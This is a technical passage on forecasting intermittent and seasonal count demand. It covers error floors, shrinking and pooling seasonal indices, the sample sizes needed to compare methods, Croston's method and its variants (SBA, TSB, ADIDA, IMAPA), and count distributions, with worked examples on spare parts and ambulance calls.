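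The same split applies to forecasts of whole distributions. Logarithmic loss is minus the logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to the actual outcome. In *On the Limits of Prediction*, Catt (2026) divides the expected loss into noise, which is the entropy of the outcome given the available information, and missed signal, which is the divergence of the forecast from the true distribution. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026) concludes that a more complex model can reduce only the missed signal. It also uses Fano's inequality to argue that low forecastability implies a high minimum error rate. This does not hold for very sparse counts, because the bound is above zero only when the entropy exceeds one bit, and a Poisson count with a mean of 0.3 has an entropy of 0.997 bits. A forecast of zero for that count is right 74% of the time, even though its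 forecastability is low.

Annual counts of Atlantic storms show the error floor in real data. Wesley, Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Bound on forecasting skill for models of North Atlantic tropical cyclone counts*, studied a series that averages about ten storms a year and estimated that no model of independent Poisson counts can have an expected MAE below 2.51 storms. A regression on three climate indices had an MAE of 2.46, with a margin of 0.10. An Elastic Net, a regression that shrinks or drops weak inputs, used maps of global sea temperatures and had an MAE of 2.51. The first regression's inputs included sea temperatures from August to October, which nobody knows before the season. When Wesley and colleagues allowed only April temperatures for that input, its error rose to 2.81, and the Elastic Net's was 2.78. The increase of about 0.3 storms probably comes from the loss of information,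 since the two models had almost the same error in both settings.

A rougher estimate of the error floor requires no assumed distribution. Steve Morlidge argues in SAS's *The "avoidability" of forecast error (Part 3)* (2013) that the best achievable mean squared error is about half that of the naive forecast when the signal changes little relative to the noise. This is because the naive forecast's error includes the noise of both the period it copies and the period it predicts. In the seasonal example, the ratio for a perfect forecast is 0.50 at a mean of 0.3 and 0.33 at a mean of 30, so the rule suits sparse series better than high-volume ones.

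General predictability scores are less reliable on sparse data. In simulations from *Time Series Forecastability Measures* (2025), a score based on each series' frequency spectrum fell sharply as sparsity increased for highly predictable series, but rose slightly for unpredictable ones.

### Estimating a seasonal pattern

Forecasters never know the seasonal pattern perfectly. Five years of monthly data contain five Januaries, and at 0.3 events a month the expected total for those Januaries is 1.5 events. The standard error of a Poisson total is the square root of its expected value, so the relative standard error of the January index is about 1/√1.5, or 80%. At 30 events a month, the expected total is 150 and the relative error is about 8%.

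Forecasting each calendar month with the average of its five past values adds λ/5 to the squared error, for a total of 1.2λ. A flat forecast averages all 60 months and adds only λ/60, but it misses the seasonal signal. The table compares the two, again with a = 0.5.

| Mean per month | Expected events per calendar month | Relative standard error | Squared error of twelve monthly averages, compared with a flat forecast |
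|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 82% | 14% higher |
| 1 | 5 | 45% | 5% higher |
| 3 | 15 | 26% | 14% lower |
| 10 | 50 | 14% | 47% lower |
| 30 | 150 | 8% | 75% lower |

Below about 1.5 events a month, a model that estimates twelve separate seasonal indices forecasts worse than one that has no seasonal terms, even though the counts are seasonal. With only two years of data, this threshold rises to about 3.7 events a month.

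Estimated indices also exaggerate seasonal variation, because their spread includes estimation error as well as the true pattern. At a mean of 0.3, the true indices have a standard deviation of 0.35 and the estimated ones about 0.86. Miller and Williams (2004) simulated 90 kinds of monthly series and found that X-12-ARIMA, a standard seasonal adjustment program, consistently overestimated seasonal variation by about as much as theory predicts. Williams (2007), in *Seasonality Shrinkage Procedures for Small Samples*, recommends shrinking the indices towards one another when the history is short.

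In the example, the best uniform shrinkage keeps about 17% of each index's deviation from the average at a mean of 0.3, 41% at a mean of 1 and 95% at a mean of 30. At a mean of 1, it turns the 5% loss into a 4% gain. At a mean of 0.3, the gain is under 1%, so shrinkage mostly just prevents a loss. Estimating fewer parameters also helps. A single sine curve needs two seasonal coefficients instead of eleven and, if the true pattern has that shape, lowers the squared error by 8% at a mean of 1.

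Weak seasonal patterns are also hard to detect. With five years of data at 0.3 a month, a test for an annual cycle with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect the swing of a = 0.5 only about one time in four. *Accuracy Is Not Service* reports that four seasonality detectors flagged at most 5.3% of its industrial series and 2.4% of the RAF series. Some of the other parts may be seasonal too, but a pattern too weak to detect in one series usually adds little to its forecast. The low rates therefore support the paper's view that ignoring seasonality was not the main reason simple methods did well.

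### Borrowing a pattern from other series

*Forecasting with combined seasonal indices* (1989) proposed estimating seasonal indices from the total demand for similar products and applying them to each product. If 100 parts each sell an average of 0.3 units a month and share a seasonal pattern, their expected total over five years is 150 sales for each calendar month. The relative error of the shared index is then 8%, the same as for one part that sells 30 a month.

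Sharing a seasonal index across series reduces accuracy when their seasonal patterns differ. In *Formation of Seasonal Groups and Application of Seasonal Indices*, Boylan, Chen and colleagues (2014) derived the squared error for one series with a group index as the sum of three terms: the series' own noise, including the error in its estimated level; the noise in the group index, which shrinks as the group grows if the series are independent; and the squared distance between the series' pattern and the group's, which more data does not reduce. Noisy series gain accuracy from the group ("borrow strength"), while quiet ones can lose it ("borrow weakness").

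At very low counts, group indices can beat individual ones even when the distance term is large. Suppose a part averaging 0.3 a month peaks in winter, and a planner gives it the indices of a large group with exactly the opposite pattern, an equally strong summer peak. The group's indices add 0.045 to the squared error, while the part's own estimated indices add 0.055. A flat forecast beats both because it adds only 0.011, the seasonal signal it misses. On sparse series, the fact that group indices beat individual ones is therefore not evidence that the group's pattern is right, and the comparison also needs a non-seasonal benchmark.

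Boylan and colleagues tested their results on 218 lighting products, using four years of monthly data to forecast a fifth. Group indices lowered the sMAPE one month ahead from 50.4% to about 49%, but raised it nine months ahead from 54.7% to between 56% and 57%. Choosing the better type of index for each product lowered it to about 48% one month ahead and 51 to 52% nine months ahead. They chose by each product's forecast error, so if that error came from the test year, some of the improvement was automatic. The study supports the theory, but its median product sold about 3,450 units a month, so it doesn't show how large the gains are at low counts.

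Partial pooling moves each estimate part of the way towards the group average. Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2024), in *Forecasting with panel data*, compared it with full pooling and separate models on 187 categories of consumer prices. Fully pooled forecasts were the best of all methods for 20% of the series and the worst for 40%. Prices are not counts, but full pooling carries the same risk for both. An empirical Bayes method, which estimates from the data how much to pool, beat the separate models on 98% of the series and was never the worst.

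For intermittent demand, *When Does Pooling Pay?* (Bai and Chu, 2025) estimates each item's chance of demand by giving a weight of n/(n + φ) to the item's own past and the rest to the group, where n is the number of periods of history and φ is larger when the items are more alike. The median weight on an item's own past was 0.11 on RAF, 0.42 on Auto, 0.63 on Carparts and at least 0.90 on two daily retail datasets. Removing the group information raised the quantile loss by 5% on Auto and 12% on RAF when only six months of history were available, but by only about 1% with full histories.

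Finer groups hardly helped on any dataset, and on Carparts, removing even the single group lowered the loss by 2.2%. On RAF, with the full history, Bai and Chu's model scored 0.268 and an all-zero forecast scored 0.267, so pooling there may mainly have prevented bad estimates.

A model that discounts old data needs the group's data more, because its effective history stops growing. If each month counts 5% less than the next, the effective history n can never exceed 20 months, however long the records are. Global models share information across series in a similar way, usually without explicit groups.

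### Adding series up and splitting them again

The total for the 100 parts averages 30 a month, so knowing the pattern perfectly removes 79% of the squared error in forecasting the total, compared with 3.6% for a single part. This assumes that the parts' random variation is independent. If every pair has a correlation of 0.05, perhaps because all the parts serve the same fleet, the variance of the random variation in the total is almost six times as large, and knowing the pattern removes only 39% of the squared error.

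Summing counts over time has a smaller effect, because it also smooths out the seasonal pattern. For one part averaging 0.3 a month, the removable share is 3.6% in monthly data and 8.5% in quarterly data. It is zero in annual data, because every year contains the whole seasonal cycle.

None of this makes an individual part more predictable. If a planner divides a perfect forecast of the total equally among the parts, each part's error is still its own noise, λ. If the parts have different patterns, the equal split also brings back the distance term from Boylan and colleagues' formula. Even knowing next month's actual total would remove only 1% of the noise for each of 100 equal parts, because the total does not show which parts will be ordered. Adding up the parts helps a forecaster estimate a shared pattern and makes the total easier to forecast, which is enough if the decision concerns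 the total.

The same holds for splitting a longer period into months, which also hides recent changes. ADIDA and IMAPA, covered in the next section, forecast from such longer periods. In *Accuracy Is Not Service*, smoothing the original monthly data beat temporal aggregation for 70% to 88% of the parts.

### How much data a comparison needs

Suppose that one forecast equals the true Poisson mean and another misses it by δ. The difference between their squared errors averages δ², but it varies from one observation to the next with a standard deviation of 2δ√λ. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, a test needs about this many independent observations:

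n = 7.85 × (standard deviation / mean difference)² = 31.4 λ/δ²

If the second forecast's squared error is 2% higher, δ² = 0.02λ and n is about 1,570 at any volume. In the seasonal example at 0.3 a month, the flat forecast's error is 3.75% higher than the perfect forecast's, so detecting the difference in a single series would take about 840 months, or 70 years.

That case is favourable because one forecast is perfect and the other is close to it. Real models often make different mistakes. If two models each miss signal equal to about 10% of the noise, and their errors are unrelated, detecting a 2% difference takes nearly 14,000 observations.

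Correlation between series further raises the number of series needed. An unusually busy December can favour the same model on thousands of series at once. If the differences in error have an average correlation of ρ across series in the same period, m series provide as much information as m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones, which cannot exceed 1/ρ. The table gives the number needed in the favourable case, assuming that periods are independent.

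| Correlation between series | 12 periods | 28 periods | 100 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 131 | 57 | 16 |
| 0.005 | 377 | 78 | 17 |
| 0.01 | impossible | 127 | 19 |
| 0.05 | impossible | impossible | 70 |

With a correlation of 0.01, no number of series is enough in a twelve-month test. Repeating the test at later dates helps more than adding series.

The M5 test set has 30,490 series over 28 days. If all those observations were independent, it could detect a difference as small as 0.004%, but with a correlation of 0.01 the smallest detectable difference is 1.1%. Standard significance tests such as the Diebold–Mariano test can detect trivial differences in datasets this large, so Corani and colleagues suggest Bayesian tests with a region of practical equivalence, a range of differences that the researcher declares negligible in advance.

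Failing to detect a difference between two methods does not show that they are equivalent. *Accuracy Is Not Service* ranked 38 methods within 31 types of demand. Two methods' average ranks had to differ by 10.9 places to count as different, but the top twenty spanned only 9.1, so the test could not distinguish between any of them. A direct comparison of the pretrained model TimesFM with a weighted moving average gave a p-value of 0.110, which the paper notes "does not establish equivalence".

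To support equivalence within 2%, a 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie entirely between −2% and +2%. If the methods are equal, this takes about 9% more data than detecting a 2% difference with the same variability. The storm study falls far short of that standard. The Elastic Net's error was 0.05 storms higher than the regression's, with a standard error of 0.12 from only five blocks of years, so a 95% interval runs from the Elastic Net being about 12% better to 16% worse. This comparison is too imprecise to show that neither model can improve much, so Wesley and colleagues' argument for that depends on the Poisson floor.

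## Seasonal models and Croston's method

A seasonal model can forecast higher demand in January than in June, but it usually treats demand as a continuous quantity that varies symmetrically around its mean. Croston's method handles zeros explicitly but forecasts the same demand for both months. Both are local models, so each is estimated from only the few events in one series.

### How seasonal models make a forecast

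The seasonal naive method repeats the value from one cycle earlier, so its forecast for next January is last January's count. It has no parameters to estimate, but it copies the random variation of the month it repeats. In the Poisson example of the previous section, where mean demand is three times as high in the busiest month as in the quietest, its mean squared error is 2λ. Half of this comes from the month it copies and half from the month it predicts. A flat forecast has an error of λ + λ²/8, so the seasonal naive method is more accurate only when demand averages more than eight events a month.

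Exponential smoothing averages past values with weights that shrink as the values get older. Its simple form keeps one number, the level ℓ, and moves it a fraction α of the way towards each new value y:

ℓₜ = αyₜ + (1 − α)ℓₜ₋₁

ETS (error, trend, seasonal) is the wider family of such models. Its additive seasonal form, without a trend, also keeps a term s for each calendar month:

ℓₜ = α(yₜ − sₜ₋₁₂) + (1 − α)ℓₜ₋₁

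sₜ = γ(yₜ − ℓₜ₋₁) + (1 − γ)sₜ₋₁₂

The forecast for next January is the current level plus January's latest term.

ARIMA models predict a value from a weighted sum of recent values and recent forecast errors, often after replacing each value by its change since the previous period. Seasonal ARIMA adds terms of the same kind one cycle back. One of the simplest versions for monthly data is:

ŷₜ₊₁ = yₜ₋₁₁ + φ(yₜ − yₜ₋₁₂)

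This is the seasonal naive forecast plus a fraction φ of the latest month's change from the same month a year earlier.

### What goes wrong when counts are low

According to the textbook section *Time series of counts*, treating counts as continuous makes no perceptible difference if they never fall below about 100, but it matters for small counts. If φ is 0.6 and a part sold four units last December, none in January and none this December, the forecast for next January is 0 + 0.6 × (0 − 4) = −2.4 units. A program can replace negative forecasts with zero, but this raises the average forecast because the forecasts that are too high remain unchanged.

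A single customer's order can also make a month look seasonal. If a part that averages 0.3 units a month sells three in one January, a γ of 0.2 raises January's seasonal term by about 0.54. The forecast for the following January is then about 0.84, nearly three times the average.

Prediction intervals have a similar problem, because standard ETS and ARIMA programs assume normally distributed errors. In the example used for the accuracy measures, the chance of demand is 0.3 and its average size is 5, so the mean is 1.5 per period. A normal distribution with the right mean and variance puts 28% of its probability below zero. Its 90% quantile is 4.8, which demand exceeds in 17% of periods instead of 10%. Ebrahim and colleagues simulated this process and found that automatic ARIMA forecast the mean about as well as Croston-type methods, but its average quantile loss was higher, at 0.341 to 0.380,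 compared with 0.282 to 0.314 for the historical distribution.

Automatic selection can exclude badly estimated seasonal terms, but it can also exclude real ones. Many programs choose between models with AICc, an information criterion that penalises extra parameters more heavily in short series. The seasonal ETS model above has 15 parameters, including its starting values, while simple exponential smoothing has three. With 24 months of data, AICc selects the seasonal model only if it reduces the squared error on the training data by about 97%. With 60 months, the required reduction is about 44%.

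In the Poisson example with five years of data, twelve seasonal indices improve the forecast above about 1.5 events a month, whereas AICc would typically keep them only above about 3.5. Dropping them is therefore right for the sparsest series, but between those two volumes, keeping them would reduce squared error by up to about 17%.

The loss of accuracy is much larger for busy series with short histories. Ebrahim and colleagues generated series from a seasonal ETS model with a swing of 10 units either side of the level and random errors of about 2. Given 24 months of data, automatic ETS selected a seasonal model for none of these series, and its MASE was 3.03, against 1.14 for seasonal naive. On data from a seasonal ARIMA process, it selected a seasonal model for 8.5% of the series. Automatic ARIMA never selected one for either process. A published result for "AutoETS" or "AutoARIMA" on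 short histories may therefore come from a non-seasonal model, even if the researchers supplied the correct seasonal period.

### Croston's method step by step

Simple exponential smoothing has no seasonal component to estimate wrongly, but its forecast is highest just after a demand, which is often when a stock system recalculates its orders. In the example with a mean of 1.5, an α of 0.2 gives an average forecast of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 2.2 immediately after a demand, which is 47% too high, although the forecast is unbiased over all periods. The survey *Forecasting* calls this overestimate an "issue point" bias and traces Croston's 1972 method to it.

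Croston's method smooths the size of demand and the interval between demands separately. When a demand of size z arrives q periods after the previous one, the method updates both estimates:

ẑ(new) = αz + (1 − α)ẑ(old)

q̂(new) = αq + (1 − α)q̂(old)

forecast = ẑ / q̂

In a period without demand, neither estimate changes.

The table applies the method to the first ten months of the pump-seal series, with α = 0.2. Each row gives the estimates at the end of that month. The last four columns show other methods for comparison, including SBA and TSB, two modifications of Croston's method described in the next two subsections.

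| Month | Demand | Size ẑ | Interval q̂ | Croston | SBA | TSB probability | TSB | Simple smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.20 | 2.00 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.20 | 2.00 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
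| 6 | 0 | 1.20 | 2.00 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| 7 | 0 | 1.20 | 2.00 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.16 | 2.40 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| 9 | 0 | 1.16 | 2.40 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.16 | 2.40 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

The estimates start in month 2, with a size of one and an interval of two months counted from the beginning of the data. That interval is a guess, because the data do not show when the previous demand came. Petropoulos, Kourentzes and Nikolopoulos (2016) point out in *Another look at estimators for intermittent demand* that forecasters sometimes ignore it for this reason. In month 4, two seals go out after another two-month gap, so the size estimate rises to 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 and the interval stays at 2. In month 8, one seal goes out after a four-month gap. The size estimate falls to 1.16, the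 interval rises to 2.4, and the forecast becomes 1.16 / 2.4 = 0.48 seals a month.

Croston's method produces a rate rather than a probability distribution. In *Multiplicative State-Space Models for Intermittent Time Series*, Svetunkov and Boylan (2017) call it a filter, meaning a set of updating equations with no statistical model behind it. Earlier attempts to find such a model added a random error to demand, which allowed negative demand. Svetunkov and Boylan instead proposed multiplicative errors, which are the basis of the iETS models covered in the next section.

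### The upward bias and the SBA correction

Croston's forecast is too high on average because it divides by an estimate of the mean interval between demands. Suppose the true mean interval is four months, and the estimate is two months half the time and six months the other half. The estimate is right on average, but the forecast rate averages (1/2 + 1/6) / 2 = 0.33 demands a month, while the true rate is 0.25. Syntetos and Boylan (2001) identified the error in Croston's derivation and proposed a modification.

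If demand occurs independently with probability p in each period, the intervals have a mean of 1/p and a variance of (1 − p)/p². Exponential smoothing multiplies that variance by α/(2 − α). A second-order Taylor approximation then gives:

average of 1/q̂ ≈ p × [1 + α(1 − p)/(2 − α)]

Croston's method assumes that demand sizes and intervals are independent, so its demand forecast is too high by the same proportion as its estimate of how often demand occurs. With a demand probability of p = 0.3 per period and a smoothing constant of α = 0.2, the bias is about 8%. It approaches 11% as demand becomes very rare.

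The Syntetos–Boylan approximation (SBA) multiplies the forecast by a constant:

SBA forecast = (1 − α/2) × ẑ / q̂

SBA's factor of 1 − α/2 cancels the bias for very rare demand, where Croston's average forecast is about 1 + α/(2 − α), or 1/(1 − α/2), times the true mean. For more frequent demand it corrects too much, and the average forecast is about (1 − αp/2) times the true mean. With α = 0.2, that is 3% too low at p = 0.3 and 10% too low for an item that sells in every period. At this α, SBA's downward bias is larger than Croston's upward bias when p is above about 0.53. *On the bias of Croston's forecasting method* describes this overcompensation. Another variant, by Syntetos, also subtracts α/2 from the interval in the denominator, which corrects the forecast for items that sell in every period but slightly increases its variance.

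The correction hardly changes a forecast's accuracy score. In the example with a mean of 1.5, Croston's bias of about 0.12 units adds 0.2% to the squared error. The correction matters more for stock, because the excess adds up to about 1.4 units over twelve periods.

SBA's best-known test is in Syntetos and Boylan's *The accuracy of intermittent demand estimates*, which compared it with Croston's method, simple exponential smoothing and a 13-period moving average on the 3,000 Auto series. SBA was more accurate than Croston's method, which is a little puzzling because SBA should have the larger bias on these data. Demand occurs in about 77% of months, and at that frequency and α = 0.2 the formulas above give an upward bias of about 3% for Croston's method and a downward bias of about 8% for SBA. The error measures may explain part of the result. They included a geometric average of errors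 and the percentage of series on which each method was better, and both tend to favour lower forecasts when demand is skewed.

### When demand stops

In the table, Croston's forecast stays at 0.48 after month 8 because it changes only when another demand arrives. If the depot retires the pump in month 10, the method will keep forecasting 0.48 seals a month forever, which adds up to 11.6 over the next two years. SBA has the same fault. *Forecasting Intermittent Demand by Hyperbolic-Exponential Smoothing* (Prestwich, Tarim and colleagues, 2013) describes an inventory company that dealt with this by setting the forecast to zero after two years without demand.

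The TSB method, named after Teunter, Syntetos and Babai, replaces the interval with the probability of demand and updates it in every period. With o equal to one in a period with demand and zero otherwise:

p̂ₜ = βoₜ + (1 − β)p̂ₜ₋₁

forecast = p̂ₜẑₜ

The size estimate still changes only when demand occurs. Each month without demand now lowers the forecast by a fraction β, so the seal's forecast falls from 0.31 in month 10 to about 0.001 two years later. The method also avoids the bias from dividing by an estimated interval.

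It is hard to distinguish an obsolete part from one that is still in use but rarely demanded. A part with a 10% chance of demand each month has a 28% chance of going a whole year without any. Over such a year, TSB with β = 0.2 reduces the part's forecast by 93%, although its chance of demand has not changed. With β = 0.05 the reduction is 46%, but the forecast for an obsolete part also falls more slowly.

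The same smoothing constant also covers different lengths of time in the two methods. At 0.2, exponential smoothing is about as precise as an average of nine observations. For this part, nine observations are nine intervals in Croston's method, or about 90 months, but only nine months in TSB. A comparison that uses 0.2 for both therefore gives TSB a much shorter memory. Petropoulos and colleagues cite earlier work in which Croston's method, SBA and TSB performed very similarly once their smoothing constants were optimised.

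In simulations by Prestwich and colleagues, SBA performed very well with steady demand, followed by TSB. When the probability of demand fell gradually to zero, or dropped to zero halfway through 120 periods, TSB had the lowest errors at its best settings. Small smoothing constants suited steady demand and large ones suited changing demand. Prestwich and colleagues also proposed a compromise in which the forecast falls in proportion to 1/(q̂ + β(τ − 1)/2), where τ is the time since the last demand. After two more years without demand, this method would forecast about 0.24 seals a month, half of Croston's figure.

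On the RAF data, Kislinskii and Hameed found that TSB's RMSSE was 11% lower than SBA's at a three-month horizon and 7% lower at six months, but the two were practically equal at twelve. TSB may have done better at the shorter horizons because some of the parts had become obsolete. But TSB also forecasts less demand after a run of zeros, and low forecasts score better over short test periods even under RMSSE, so these results don't show that TSB estimated mean demand better.

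### Aggregating over time: ADIDA and IMAPA

ADIDA, the aggregate–disaggregate intermittent demand approach, removes zeros by using longer periods. It sums the series over non-overlapping blocks of k periods, forecasts the next block's total, usually with simple exponential smoothing, and divides that forecast by k. Petropoulos and colleagues mention setting k to either the average demand interval or the time that an order must cover (the lead time plus the interval between stock reviews).

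The seal had demand in three of its first ten months, which suggests blocks of three months. Counting back from month 10 and dropping month 1, the blocks contain 3, 0 and 1 seals. Starting from the first block's total and using α = 0.2, the smoothed total falls to 2.4 and then 2.12, so the forecast is 2.12 / 3 = 0.71 seals a month. Average demand over the ten months was only 0.40 seals a month. The forecast is high because the first block still has 64% of the weight. Aggregation reduces the number of zeros, but it also reduces the number of observations available to correct a poor starting value.

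IMAPA applies the same procedure with several block lengths and averages the forecasts. For the seal, blocks of one, two and three months give forecasts of 0.32, 0.39 and 0.71, which average 0.47. This avoids relying on a single block length, but *Elucidate structure in intermittent demand series* (Kourentzes and Athanasopoulos, 2020) describes the reported gains as relatively small. In Kislinskii and Hameed's RAF experiments, ADIDA and IMAPA gave nearly identical results because their software set ADIDA's block length to the average demand interval.

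### One rate for the whole horizon

Croston's method, SBA, TSB, ADIDA and IMAPA, as usually applied, forecast the same rate for every future period, so their six-month forecast is six times their one-month forecast, whatever the time of year. In the seasonal Poisson example, a correct annual average would understate demand in the busy half of the year by 24%. For a part that averages 0.3 units a month, the forecast for those six months would be 1.8 units, when expected demand is 2.4. That gap is well within random variation for one part but substantial across hundreds of parts with the same peak.

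One published modification multiplies Croston's forecast by seasonal indices. Kourentzes and Athanasopoulos object that its test used only simulated data and compared it only with exponential smoothing. They also consider the approach unnatural because they expect seasonality in intermittent demand to change how often orders arrive, and this pattern becomes visible only in longer periods.

They propose temporal hierarchies instead. For monthly data, the forecaster makes separate forecasts for periods of one, two, three, four, six and twelve months and then combines them so that they add up. In their quarterly example, the forecast for the first quarter is:

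0.083 × year + 0.208 × first half − 0.042 × second half + 0.333 × quarter

The last term is the flat forecast made from the quarterly data. Suppose the forecasts are four units for the year, three for the first half, one for the second half and one for each quarter. The combined forecasts are then 1.25 units for each of the first two quarters and 0.75 for each of the last two. They keep only half of the difference between the half-year forecasts, so the method also shrinks the seasonal pattern.

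Kourentzes and Athanasopoulos report statistically significant gains over an established intermittent-demand method in both point and quantile forecasts for aircraft spare parts. These gains may not come from seasonality, because their method also averages forecasts from six time scales, which can improve accuracy even when all six forecasts are flat.

### The 2026 seasonality audit

Forecasting a flat rate loses nothing if demand has no seasonal pattern. *Accuracy Is Not Service* tested for seasonality with four detectors: classical decomposition, a locally smoothed decomposition, the strength of the annual frequency in a Fourier analysis, and the correlation between months a year apart. They flagged at most 5.3% of the industrial parts and 2.4% of the RAF parts as seasonal.

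Low rates like these could mean that the parts are not seasonal or that they have too few events for the detectors to find a season. A typical RAF part has demand in about 10% of 84 months. Suppose its chance of demand is three times as high in the busiest month as in the quietest. A standard test for an annual cycle that wrongly flags 1% of non-seasonal parts would detect this pattern only about 5% of the time. If 40% of the parts had this pattern and the rest were not seasonal, the test would flag about 2.5% of all parts, close to the audit's result. A test that wrongly flags 2.4% of non-seasonal parts would give the same result even if none of the parts were seasonal.

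The audit is stronger evidence against extreme seasonality. If the chance of demand fell to zero in the quietest month, the same test would detect the pattern about a quarter of the time, so a rate of 2.4% would imply that only about 6% of parts had it. Detection is easier for the industrial parts, which have demand in about 30% of months, and a rate of 5.3% would be consistent with about a fifth of them having the three-to-one pattern.

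These figures depend on the assumed false-alarm rate. Running the detectors on simulated non-seasonal parts with the same number of zeros would show the actual rate. Testing the total demand for groups of similar parts would also help, although parts that peak at opposite times of year would cancel each other out.

### When a seasonal model beats a flat rate

Separate seasonal indices beat a flat rate only if the series contains enough events to estimate them. For Poisson counts with m seasons and a swing of size a, the break-even point is:

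events needed = 2(m − 1)/a²

| Seasonal pattern | Indices | Events needed, busiest season three times the quietest (a = 0.5) | Events needed, no demand in the quietest season (a = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-hour shifts in a day | 3 | 16 | 4 |
| Days of the week | 7 | 48 | 12 |
| Months of the year | 12 | 88 | 22 |

A typical RAF part has demand in only eight or nine months out of seven years, so estimating twelve separate monthly indices would make its forecast worse even if its demand were as seasonal as possible. Even if the audit missed many seasonal parts, a flat rate would still be better for most of them, unless a planner can borrow the seasonal pattern from a group of parts.

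A recent retail comparison also seems to favour flat rates. *Switch-Hurdle* (Muşat and Căbuz, 2026) tested classical methods on a 10% sample of about 40,000 daily sales series from the Romanian retailer eMAG, with a 28-day horizon. SARIMAX is seasonal ARIMA with optional outside inputs. The paper does not include the all-zero forecast, which has a WAPE of 100% by definition.

| Method | WAPE | MASE |
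|---|---|---|
| Naive | 111.1% | 1.206 |
| SARIMAX (1,1,0) | 101.7% | 1.076 |
| All-zero forecast | 100% | – |
| SARIMAX (1,1,1) | 97.7% | 1.033 |
| Croston | 93.2% | 0.985 |

Croston's WAPE is about 5% lower than that of the better SARIMAX model, but the comparison is a weak test of seasonality. The paper gives only the non-seasonal orders of the SARIMAX models. Without seasonal terms or outside inputs, a SARIMAX forecast soon becomes nearly constant, so the comparison may be between two almost flat forecasts. The all-zero forecast also beats one SARIMAX model, and its WAPE is only seven percentage points higher than Croston's. WAPE favours forecasts of the median, while Croston's method estimates the mean. The table is therefore better evidence that these series are hard to forecast from their own past than that their seasonality is unimportant.

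Emergency calls are more likely than spare parts to show useful seasonal patterns, because their main cycles repeat daily and weekly. Rezaei and Ingólfsson (2024), in *Forecasting to support EMS tactical planning*, forecast calls for each ambulance station's area in eight-hour periods, using five years of data from three cities in Alberta. A hypothetical station with 0.3 calls per period would reach the table's 16 events in about 18 days and its 48 events in about 53 days. Each daily shift occurs 1,826 times in five years, so the station would have about 550 calls from which to estimate each shift's index, with a relative standard error of about 4%. For a spare part with an average demand of 0.3 per month, the relative standard error was about 80%.

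As with a single spare part, knowing a three-to-one seasonal pattern exactly reduces the squared error for one station by only about 4%. For 30 such stations combined, the reduction is about 53% if they share the pattern and their random variation is independent. Seasonality can therefore be strong in city-wide data even when it does little to improve station-level forecasts. Avramidis, L'Ecuyer and colleagues (2007) found daily, weekly and yearly cycles, a rising trend and effects of special days in the calls of a major Canadian city.

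In *Hierarchical time series forecasting in emergency medical services*, Rostami-Tabar and Hyndman (2024) forecast daily ambulance incidents in Great Britain by type, priority and area, and found that a combination of several models was more accurate than any single one. This result favours combining models but does not show whether seasonal terms improve accuracy. A direct test would compare the same model with and without its seasonal terms, separately for groups of series with different volumes.

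## Forecasting with count distributions

Croston's method forecasts an average rate. Standard seasonal models add normally distributed errors, so they give negative demand a positive probability. A count distribution assigns probabilities only to zero and the positive whole numbers. It gives an explicit probability of no demand, and its upper tail can be much longer than its lower one. Stockkeepers need the upper tail, but a sparse series contains little information about it, so the forecast depends heavily on which count distribution is chosen.

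### The main distributions

| Distribution | How a value arises | Mean | Variance | Chance of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | Single units at a steady rate λ | λ | λ | e^(−λ) |
| Negative binomial | Random arrivals, orders of varying size | μ | μ + μ²/r | (r/(r + μ))^r |
| Zero-inflated Poisson | Zero with probability ω, otherwise Poisson | (1 − ω)λ | (1 − ω)λ(1 + ωλ) | ω + (1 − ω)e^(−λ) |
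| Hurdle-shifted | With probability π, one plus a count with mean m and variance v | π(1 + m) | πv + π(1 − π)(1 + m)² | 1 − π |
| Tweedie | A Poisson number of gamma-distributed amounts | μ | φμ^ρ | exp[−μ^(2−ρ)/(φ(2 − ρ))] |

*Forecasting the Intermittent Demand for Slow-Moving Items* (Snyder, Ord and Beaumont, 2010) explains the negative binomial as the total demand from a Poisson number of customers whose order sizes follow a logarithmic series distribution, in which single units are the most common. As r grows, the extra variance shrinks and the distribution approaches a Poisson.

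A hurdle model can have more or fewer zeros than a Poisson, whereas zero inflation can only add zeros. Demand sizes in a hurdle model can follow a shifted Poisson or a shifted negative binomial.

The Tweedie needs a power ρ between 1 and 2 to combine a positive probability of zero with continuous positive values. Forecasters round those values to get counts. Damato and colleagues illustrate the Tweedie's flexibility with distributions that all have a mean of 3 and a variance of 15. That mean and variance fully determine the negative binomial, which has a 30% chance of zero. The Tweedie's chance of zero also depends on ρ. By the formula in the table, it is 47% with ρ = 1.2, 30% with ρ = 1.5 and 5% with ρ = 1.8.

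### One mean, two tails

The pump seal from the first section had a mean of 0.67 a month and a variance of 1.39 over its twelve months. The table compares its historical distribution with a Poisson that has the same mean and a negative binomial that has the same mean and variance.

| Seals in a month | Historical distribution | Poisson | Negative binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 51% | 64% |
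| 1 | 17% | 34% | 20% |
| 2 | 8% | 11% | 9% |
| 3 | 0% | 2.5% | 3.9% |
| 4 or more | 8% | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| 99% quantile | 4 | 3 | 5 |

Both formulas give some probability to a month with three seals, a count missing from the data. The Poisson implies a month with four or more seals about once in 17 years, and the negative binomial implies one about once in 28 months. As in Kolassa's example, MAE and RMSE cannot distinguish the two distributions.

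The seal data give little basis for choosing between the Poisson and the negative binomial. Without month eleven, when four seals went out, the variance is only 14% above the mean and the two distributions are nearly identical. The negative binomial does better on larger datasets. On RAF, Corani and colleagues found that it had a better mean scaled score than the Poisson at every quantile they tested.

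### Smoothing the mean

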